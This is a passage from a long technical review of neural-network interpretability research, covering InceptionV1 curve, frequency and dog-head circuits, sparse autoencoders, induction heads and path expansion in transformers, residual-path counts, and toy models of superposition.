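The group measured how both sets of neurons responded to drawn curves. The hand-coded neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and angles, but coped less well with changes of colour and texture. They reproduce the part of the circuit that deals with shape, while some of the trained network's other weights evidently keep the response steady when an object's surface changes. A later list of open problems, *Image Model Interpretability*, still includes the questions of how well people can hand-code curve detectors and whether they can include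 colour.

The researchers found the pattern of tangent curves in InceptionV1's trained weights before they built the artificial neurons from it. This strengthens the case that they had found the method InceptionV1 uses, which similar outputs alone would not prove. If they had badly misread the pattern, the artificial neurons would probably not have detected curves at all.

### High-low frequency detectors and the tools for reading many weights

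Curve detectors might be unusually easy to understand, because people can guess that a vision network would have them. High-low frequency detectors, which compare fine and coarse detail, are less familiar, so studying them tested whether less obvious neurons could be understood too. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in the layer mixed3a, together covering all angles, and traces how the network builds and uses them.

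Each of these neurons receives input from many others, so looking at every grid separately soon becomes impractical. *Visualizing Weights* collects the group's methods for dealing with this. After labelling the neurons with feature visualisations, the researchers can lay out the grids between two families of neurons side by side, or make an image for each position of a grid showing what the weights there together make the neuron respond to. For the car detector, these images reproduce the arrangement of windows above wheels.

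Another tool is factorisation, which replaces many grids with combinations of a few patterns. For one high-low frequency detector, let W(x, y, c) be the weight at position (x, y) from earlier neuron c. The group approximated it as:

W(x, y, c) ≈ H(x, y)·h(c) + L(x, y)·l(c)

Here h and l are lists with one non-negative number for each earlier neuron, and H and L are grids of numbers that can be positive or negative. All the detectors share the same two lists, but each has its own two grids. For example, 100 earlier neurons and six detectors with 3×3 grids would have 5,400 separate weights, but the two lists and twelve grids would contain only 308 numbers.

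One list is a mixture of neurons that respond to fine detail, and the other is a mixture that responds to coarse detail. To check this, the researchers drew textures of a single fineness and rotated them. The mixtures' responses depended on the fineness and changed little with the angle, as predicted. In the grids, wherever fine detail excites a detector, coarse detail inhibits it, and vice versa. So the network makes a detector for a particular angle by placing two mixtures that have no preferred angle on opposite sides of the detector's field.

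The weights also show that the high-low frequency detectors do not get their angles from earlier neurons that already compare two sides of their field. One such neuron, number 181 in conv2d2, does feed into them, but its weights to a high-low frequency detector follow the pattern for fine detail. If its comparison of two textures mattered, those weights should instead form a positive stripe down the middle.

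The factorisation also relied on expanded weights, which ignore the nonlinear functions. The researchers called this a poor approximation of the model's behaviour but a reasonable guide to how one neuron could influence another. InceptionV1's bottleneck might also have made the two factors look cleaner, because it already forces the weights through a few neurons. The researchers found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation.

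The network mainly uses high-low frequency detectors to detect boundaries. In the next layer, mixed3b, eight of the twenty neurons with the strongest connections from these detectors help detect boundaries. Neuron 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries. It responds to a change of detail in either direction across a vertical line, and to edges, contrasts of colour and the ends of lines. Negative weights also let a later neuron respond to a region that should continue without a boundary.

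Factorisation has drawbacks that made the group cautious about using it everywhere. A factor can mix several meanings, just as a neuron can. For a boundary detector, a simple version of the method puts both directions of change into one factor, which hides the difference between them. Factors also don't line up with the network's ReLUs. And if researchers choose different factors for each neuron, their findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

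The usual alternative was to look only at the largest weights. This leaves out many small ones, and the group said they did not know how much of the explanation depends on them.

### Dog heads facing left and right

Labels become less certain beyond early vision, where whether to call something a shape or an object is partly a judgement. Neuron 406 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, at first looked like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it fires for the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so a better label would be a tilted circle in three dimensions.

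The photographs that excite a still deeper neuron, number 409 in mixed4b, show dogs' heads. In his slides, Olah asked how anyone could know that the neuron wasn't detecting snouts, or a kind of fur that appears only on heads. Feature visualisation helped to answer this, because the optimised image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head. Olah and colleagues also suggested rendering a dog's head from different angles with a 3D model, the equivalent of drawing curves. But they noted that such tests take a lot of effort for complicated features, and they expected to get evidence more easily from the weights.

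The most elaborate circuit in *Zoom In* detects dogs' heads and spans four layers. ImageNet includes around a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs. The circuit has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which stay separate for three layers, inhibiting each other at every step, and join in the fourth.

Olah and colleagues observed that this inhibition makes the circuit behave partly like an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The two-neuron network behaves similarly if its inputs are the evidence for each direction. Its output is high when the evidence is strong for only one direction, and zero when the evidence for both is equal.

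The grids of weights add information about position. A neuron for a head with a neck responds to a head only on the side where it should be, given which way the animal faces. The weights also depend on position where the two pathways join, so the network does more than add them up. A left-facing head excites the final neuron in an area that extends from the centre in one direction, and a right-facing head does so in an area that extends in the other, so both kinds of snout can end up at the same point.

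The group found this surprising because a network could recognise most dogs more easily, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Training instead produced a network that also keeps track of where these parts are.

Olah reported an experiment that supports this account of the pathways: deleting the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. If the detector's activity were merely correlated with the presence of dogs, deleting it would not have produced such a one-sided error. The experiment doesn't test the inhibition between the two sides or the way they join. Olah and colleagues planned to test their theory further by editing the weights. They also mentioned that parts of a head influence the later detectors through more direct routes that bypass both pathways, so the four-layer circuit is not a complete account of how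 InceptionV1 recognises a dog.

### How much of the network the catalogue covered

By 2020 the group had sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. Olah had started this partly to make sure he thought at least briefly about every neuron. The group studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes. They suspected that some families were real groupings, but others were only convenient or were guesses they had little confidence in. Many neurons in mixed3b were particularly hard to sort because they were too complicated to describe in terms of simple shapes but not yet specific to any object.

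The best overall count is in Olah's slides: the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision (the first five layers). If coverage means the share of neurons, the group understood about 850 neurons in early vision and 2,150 of the nearly 9,000 in the rest of the network, or around a quarter. These figures are for understanding what neurons respond to. The group had explained the weights between neurons in detail for far fewer of them.

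The group first expected that second task to take a week for the curve detector family, but spent months on it. They said they had grasped the main function of these neurons almost at first glance, and that this was usually possible for other families. A quick look might be enough to label a neuron, but it wouldn't have shown the gaps between the preferred angles or the sensitivity to tiny changes.

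Olah wrote in his slides that no human being understands any non-trivial neural network. He proposed fully understanding just one as a challenge for the field, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate, and asked how anyone would define success.

### Returning to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things had been a major obstacle to the original project. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's list of activations, x, as a sum of a few features from a larger dictionary: x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ. Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features on any one input.

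Gorton trained these networks on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of neurons. To judge a feature, she looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature seem clearer than it is. For the curve detectors, she also repeated the earlier test with drawn curves.

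Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles in the gaps between those detectors, where no single neuron did. InceptionV1 therefore represents more curve angles than the ten neurons do individually, but it spreads some of them over several neurons. The 80% figure for early vision counts only neurons, so a feature that belongs to no single neuron would be missing from the catalogue even if researchers had labelled every neuron.

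Neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles, split mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each angle, but the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method. She trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for using many features at once, and the third feature became weaker as the other two became stronger. This fits her suspicion, although it shows that the features a researcher finds depend on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses.

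Other neurons split in similar ways. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the original catalogue had left unclassified, separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. A boundary detector that preferred fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented these as examples; she did not systematically measure how many neurons the method clarifies. She also did not trace the weights between the new features, so the paper clarifies individual features more than how they work together.

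Gorton trained the autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b on one branch of each layer, because InceptionV1 splits these layers into parallel branches with convolutions of different sizes. Earlier work had found that the curve detectors of mixed3b are mostly in its 5×5 branch. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) looked for the same kind of grouping in the later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. He reports examples in the 5×5 branch of each layer and in one 1×1 branch, and argues that the pattern is consistent across layers. If that holds up, a neuron's branch would give researchers a first clue to what it detects in the part of the network the original group had explained least.

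## Shallow transformers and the growth of paths with depth, from 2021

A researcher can trace a curve detector in InceptionV1 back one layer at a time, because each layer reads only from the one before. A transformer's layers all read from the same residual stream, so the programme needed a different method when Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues started with transformers of zero, one and two layers, the first language models the programme explained in detail. They removed the MLP layers, where they had made much less progress, so these models had none of the neurons that the programme had begun by studying.

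Such a model consists of an embedding, attention heads and an unembedding. These parts mostly multiply and add, so the researchers could multiply the parts' weights together to get tables that relate one token to another. To keep the equations short, they left out biases and the rescaling step before each layer.

### From word pairs to one term per head

A transformer with no layers turns the present token into its embedding, then turns the embedding straight into scores for the next token:

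scores = W_U·W_E·t

Here t is a list with a 1 for the present token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. W_E holds the embedding weights and W_U the unembedding weights, and their product has one number for every pair of tokens. Since no information moves between positions, this model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger transformers contain the same term, because the embedding also reaches the output without passing through any layer.

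With one layer, attention heads can bring in earlier tokens. Each head computes a query from the position where it will write (the destination) and a key from each position it could draw on (the sources). The match between them is a score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ·W_QK·xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the contents of the residual stream at destination i and source j. The softmax function turns these scores into the head's shares, Aᵢⱼ. A head "attends" to a source if it gives that source a large share. The head then multiplies each source's contents by a second table, W_OV, and adds the results, weighted by the shares, to the destination.

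Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK (query-key) circuit and the OV (output-value) circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head gets its information, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. For the whole one-layer model, the scores at position i are:

scoresᵢ = W_U·W_E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ·(W_U·W_OVʰ·W_E)·tⱼ

A model with 12 heads therefore has 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. This rewriting, called the path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output, so researchers can study each term separately.

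Each head's term links a source token, the present token and a predicted token. For instance, if "keep" appeared earlier and the present token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind". The split into two circuits explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word attended to "keep", so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights.

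Most heads in the researchers' one-layer model copied, meaning that when a head attended to a token, it raised the score of that token and of similar ones. They measured this with the eigenvalues of the OV table, where a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads. The researchers did not regard positive eigenvalues as proof of copying, because a table can have them even if some tokens lower their own scores.

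The one-layer model is a useful test of what a complete explanation would look like. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues thought they understood the model as one understands a large database, in that they knew how its algorithm worked but nobody could keep all its contents in mind. A single entry could also be misleading, since a head may have a weight of zero only because another head already has the same effect.

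### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read the embedding plus everything the first layer wrote. A first-layer head can therefore change a later head's queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition) or the contents it copies (V-composition). Changes to queries and keys affect where the later head attends. V-composition chains two movements of information into one, so two heads that each copy from the previous token together copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head.

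In the model they examined most closely, composition mainly served to form what they called induction heads. A first-layer head attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, the induction heads, used its output in their keys. If the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and predicts that the same token will come next.

Suppose the text is "red fox and red", with one token per word. The following scores are invented:

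| Position | Token | Written by the first head | Match with the query "red" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | fox | previous token was "red" | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | and | previous token was "fox" | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | red | previous token was "and" | 0 | 0.007 |

The first head copies each token's identity one position forward. At position 4, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "red", and compares it with these copied identities instead of with the tokens themselves. Only position 2 matches, so the head puts nearly all of its attention there. The OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the score of "fox".

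Without the first head, all four scores would be 0 and each position would get a share of 0.25. Someone who looked only at the induction head's attention would see that it picks out "fox", but not that it does so because of the word before "fox". A one-layer model can't pick out a token by the word before it, since its keys depend only on the token at each position. Its heads can copy "fox" only where their training makes "fox" a plausible next word.

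The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Although this was very unlike the model's training text, the induction heads still attended to the right places. The theory also predicts two properties of the weights. The OV circuit should copy, and the part of the QK circuit that runs through the first head should match identical tokens. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both, consistent with these predictions.

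Even for this small model, the account needed correcting because a bug in the group's software had distorted its diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram kept the main connection but showed more composition, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Induction heads in larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of a language model's ability to learn from its context comes from these heads. Models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, so the researchers measured in-context learning by the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

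They also changed the definition of an induction head. Identifying these heads from the weights was too complicated in large models with MLP layers, so they counted any head that, in a repeated random sequence, attended to the token after the earlier copy of the present token and raised that token's score. This test identifies a behaviour but not the circuit that produces it. In OpenAI's GPT-2, they found evidence of a different mechanism. One head finds an earlier copy of the present token and passes on its position, and a later head uses this to attend to the token after it.

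Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in-context learning rose suddenly from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer models developed neither. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token into its keys, which removes the need for a second layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

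The clearest causal evidence came from ablation. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, ablation showed that the heads contribute to in-context learning but only suggested that they account for most of it, because removing a head also disrupts any MLP computation that uses its output.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. Their evidence for these models was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, and they had only 15 snapshots of training to compare. They also gave a plausible alternative explanation. The sudden change could be when a model first learns to combine layers, and other combinations of heads might form at the same time and produce much of the in-context learning.

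They also found induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One followed corresponding words across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. These cases make it plausible that induction heads have a broad role, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction heads in general.

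*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added causal evidence in somewhat larger models by ablating all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and the largest did much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The task was to learn which tokens follow which within one sequence. Induction heads should be good at this, so the result does not settle how much they matter for ordinary text.

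### Counting the paths

The path expansion extends to any number of attention layers. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or passes through one of the heads. With H heads in each of L layers, there are 1 + H choices per layer and (1 + H)^L paths in total. For 12 heads per layer, the numbers are:

| Heads on the path | Paths in 2 layers | Paths in 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
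| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 | none | 380,160 |
| Any number | 169 | about 2.3 × 10^13 |

A person reading one path per second would need about 740,000 years to read every path in the 12-layer model. This model has only six times as many heads as the two-layer model but more than 100 billion times as many paths. Most of these paths are long, and about 38% go through a head in every layer.

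This count covers only the routes by which information reaches the output, taking each head's attention shares as given. The shares depend on attention scores, which also expand into terms. In a second-layer head, the query and key sides have 13 terms each, so the scores have 169. In a twelfth-layer head, each side has 13^11 terms, so the scores have 13^22, or about 3 × 10^24.

The number of paths grows with depth because a layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, any component can therefore influence any later one. GPT-3's 96 layers form 4,560 directly connected pairs, whereas they would form only 95 if each layer read only from the one before.

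The stream also has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later layers. Some neurons and heads seem to free up space by reading information from the stream and writing back its negative.

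A component can therefore affect the output both directly and through later components. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the contribution of a head's output a as:

scores = W_U·a + W_U·R(a)

The direct effect, W_U·a, takes one multiplication to compute. The indirect effect, W_U·R(a), includes everything that later layers do with the head's output. The translation head found by Olsson and colleagues shows why the direct effect may not be enough. Its direct effect favoured the correct translation overall, but when the head attended to the matching word, it did not always raise the right score directly. The researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output.

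Researchers can make the problem smaller by counting connections between components instead of complete paths. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a small transformer with two attention layers and two MLP layers. If each layer counts as one block, every block and the output can read from the embedding and all earlier blocks, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 connections. There are 2^4 = 16 paths. With 24 blocks, there would be 325 connections but almost 17 million paths. The paper reports strong evidence that a sparse set of connections governs each of the four algorithms the small model can learn. Treating a whole layer as a block keeps the count low, but researchers still have to explain how each block works internally.

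### Where the sum of paths stops being exact

The expansion is a sum of linear terms only if the attention shares are fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first records every head's shares, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens.

In the "red fox and red" example, the recorded pattern puts 0.980 of the attention on position 2. If "fox" changes to "dog", the frozen model correctly predicts "dog". But if the first "red" changes to "blue", there is no longer a match, and an unfrozen induction head would fall back to attending to the start of the text and do nothing. The frozen model would still attend to position 2 and predict "fox". Freezing therefore shows exactly what the heads moved on one text, but not why they moved it. Later methods that trace a single prompt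 also freeze attention patterns.

MLP layers cause a more basic problem, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose one path brings +3 to a ReLU neuron and another brings −5. The neuron computes ReLU(−2) = 0, but applying the ReLU to each path separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. No rule applied to each path separately gives results that add up to the right answer for every input, for the same reason that multiplying weights failed in the absolute-difference network.

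The method still works on either side of an MLP neuron. Elhage and colleagues show that a neuron's input, before the nonlinear function, expands into a direct term and one term per head, just as the output scores of a one-layer model do. The last MLP layer's neurons also affect the scores linearly. But the expansion can't continue through the nonlinear function, so researchers have to work out what each neuron represents, as with InceptionV1. The group had little success at this. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

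MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLP layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that attention-only methods could explain less than the remaining third. A smaller difficulty is that the amount of rescaling varies with the input, which makes it hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

### The reply that most paths hardly matter

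A huge number of paths is an obstacle only if many of them affect the output. Elhage and colleagues tested whether many do in their two-layer model, without computing all 169 terms. They recorded the attention shares, then ran the model with those shares fixed, saving each head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream. This left only the direct path. On the next run, they replaced each head's output with the one saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through at most one head. Each further run would allow paths through one more head, so a 12-layer model would need around a dozen runs instead of trillions.

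In the two-layer model, the 144 paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. The paths through single heads reduced it more, especially those through second-layer heads. But because the test held attention patterns fixed, it covered only V-composition. It counted an induction head's path to the output as a single-head path, even though where that head attends depends on another head. The researchers also thought that longer chains of heads might matter more in larger models.

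*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) had reported similar evidence from image classifiers. A residual network with n blocks of layers has 2^n paths, since a path can go through or skip each block. Veit et al. trained one with 54 blocks and deleted blocks one at a time. No deletion noticeably changed the accuracy, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of VGG, a network without connections that skip layers, reduced its accuracy to chance.

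Deleting blocks destroys long paths much faster than short ones. If 10 of the 54 blocks are deleted, about 34% of the paths through five blocks survive, compared with about one in 2,800 of the paths through 27. Deleting ten blocks raised the error rate from about 6% to around 20%, so the network was still right on most inputs.

Veit and colleagues also measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. It shrank exponentially with the number of blocks on a path. Nearly all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using only a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, which kept the paths short. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) added support with a 14-layer network that had ten parallel functions in each block. Its error rate was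 6.42%, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with as many parameters.

These results are good evidence that classifying small images did not require very long chains of computation. They are less useful for interpreting a network, because 0.45% of 2^54 paths is still about 80 trillion. The blocks also contain ReLUs, so their paths are not separate terms that add up to the output, unlike the paths in an attention-only model with fixed attention shares. A path that carries little gradient on average during training could also still matter for a particular input afterwards.

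### Measurements in current language models

Recent studies of large transformers also find that much of the depth adds little new, although they measure different things. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how many statistically distinguishable states the residual stream passes through. In models with 7 billion or more parameters, the estimate is less than a twentieth of the number of layers. The paper warns against concluding that the remaining layers are wasted. Two statistically similar states may also differ in a detail that determines a particular prediction.

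*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures how small changes to the residual stream spread through all the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Of 4,096 possible directions of change at the start, only about seven have much effect at the end. In OLMo, another language model, the figure was about 326 before training and about 42 after 1.41 million training steps, so the narrowing comes from training, not the architecture. But this measure combines all the paths, so the result could mean that a few paths dominate or that many paths push in the same few directions. Those directions may also differ from one input to the next.

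Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) provide the most direct evidence about connections between layers in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed these contributions substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers therefore seem to refine the prediction mostly through direct paths to the output, largely independently of one another.

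This supports the short-path reply for half of the network. In the other half, layers do build on each other, and Csordás and colleagues looked for direct connections between them. They removed one layer's contribution from a later layer's input, without letting the change affect the layers in between. When they considered only effects on later tokens, a few pairs of layers stood out, which is consistent with mechanisms like induction heads. The layers in these pairs were not always close together, so a researcher tracing a circuit back from one layer can't search only the neighbouring layers.

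## More features than neurons, from 2020

*Zoom In* calls neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Its main example is 4e:55 (neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e), which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it detects a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because feature visualisation brought out a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of such neurons in machine learning back to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, and neuroscientists have a similar concept called mixed selectivity.

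Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections, and a researcher can't consider these individually because they all share one number. Suppose the earlier neuron responds to both car fronts and cat faces. The weight might exist because car fronts are evidence for something the later neuron detects, but cat faces will excite the later neuron too. The problem gets worse with depth. A path through ten neurons with five meanings each has 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations of meanings.

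*Zoom In* also describes a car detector in InceptionV1's layer mixed4c that responds only to cars. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing is "in some sense, deliberate", and called it superposition. They suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

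### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on very small networks, using artificial data so that they knew every feature in advance. Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to reconstruct it:

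h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), which is the same as ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared reconstruction error, with errors on important features counting for more. Each entry of the matrix WᵀW gives the effect of one feature's input on the output for a feature, either the same one or another.

Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. Three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, but they can be 120 degrees apart. If each has length 1, every feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) to the other two. With zero biases, the network gives:

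| Input | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the unwanted negative values and the reconstruction is perfect. When two are active, each reduces the other by half. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the network outputs zero.

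Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always output 0 for the third. If every feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the average squared errors are:

| p | Two features stored, third ignored | Three at 120°, no ReLU | Three at 120°, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
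| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.125 | 0.563 |

At p = 0.05, superposition with a ReLU has less than a tenth of the error of ignoring a feature. At p = 0.5, features interfere so often that ignoring one is better. Without the ReLU, superposition is worse than ignoring a feature in both cases. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Superposition therefore requires both a nonlinear function and sparse (rarely active) features.

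### What the toy models learned

The trained networks behaved as this calculation suggests. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by putting pairs of less important features in exactly opposite directions. A small change in sparsity or importance could abruptly move a feature from having its own dimension to sharing one, or from being ignored to being stored.

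To find out how features share space, the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated each feature's share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the three-feature example, each feature has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. In the trained networks, the shares clustered around a few values, each of which corresponds to a shape:

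| Share of a dimension | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron |
| 2/3 | triangle |
| 1/2 | pair of opposite directions |
| 2/5 | pentagon |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) |

The pentagon shows why the biases matter. When one feature is active, the values before the ReLU are roughly (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves the two values of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those too, and longer feature directions make up for the amount it subtracts from the true value.

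Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that these shapes may be peculiar to the toy model, because it treats features as independent and equally important. When the researchers made some features tend to occur together, the network put them at right angles if it had room. Features that never occurred together interfered more readily, which fits the case of the cars and dogs.

The networks described so far don't have neurons in the hidden layer, because h has no nonlinearity and rotating it changes nothing. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, features lined up with neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when features were often active, but when they were sparser, polysemantic neurons appeared, sometimes alongside neurons with a single meaning, much as in InceptionV1.

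The researchers also found that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, as in the two-neuron network at the start, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs this way. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and approximated their absolute values. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. To anyone who checked only its strongest activations, such a neuron would seem to have a single meaning.

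### Other explanations for polysemantic neurons

The toy models show that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons in real networks may have other causes. For example, the features may not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores a cat feature along (1, 1) and a car feature along (1, −1). Both neurons then carry information about cats and cars, although there are only two features and their directions are at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by features, not neurons. The features' directions must overlap, and it must still be possible to recover each feature's value to a given accuracy.

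By this definition, the car circuit in InceptionV1 is only suggestive evidence. It shows that a layer mixed a clean feature with others, but a rotation could do the same. Researchers would also have to show that the layer holds more features than it has neurons. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can't settle this, because researchers choose that size.

Neurons may also become polysemantic by chance during training. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that a network with enough neurons for all its features can still develop polysemantic neurons, because the random starting weights place a neuron near several concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports from the same work that noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can also have this effect. If so, a polysemantic neuron doesn't show that the network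 had too few neurons for its features.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) propose that many apparently polysemantic neurons in language models respond to a word, whatever it means. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a bank that lends money may detect the word "bank". They compared neuron activity for 407 ambiguous words in nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the same word used in two senses produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the different words.

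This is good evidence that common measures of polysemanticity are flawed, but it doesn't account for most polysemantic neurons. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron in GPT-2 shared a word. Yet when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for neurons that detect words, only 6.5% of the polysemantic neurons in one middle layer no longer counted as polysemantic, and the average across all layers was 10.4%. They call this a conservative lower bound, because they corrected for at most 50 neurons per word. Word detection also can't explain a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cats and cars.

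Other measures are even less specific. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. For two classes of IMDB film reviews, the two groups of most active neurons shared over 60% of their members. Two random selections would share 30%, and film reviews have a lot of language in common, so the figure is weak evidence that the neurons have unrelated meanings.

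The cause matters for tracing. If the features are merely rotated, researchers can calculate clean weights between them once they find the right directions, but in superposition the weights stay cluttered even when researchers know every feature.

### Weights that exist because features share space

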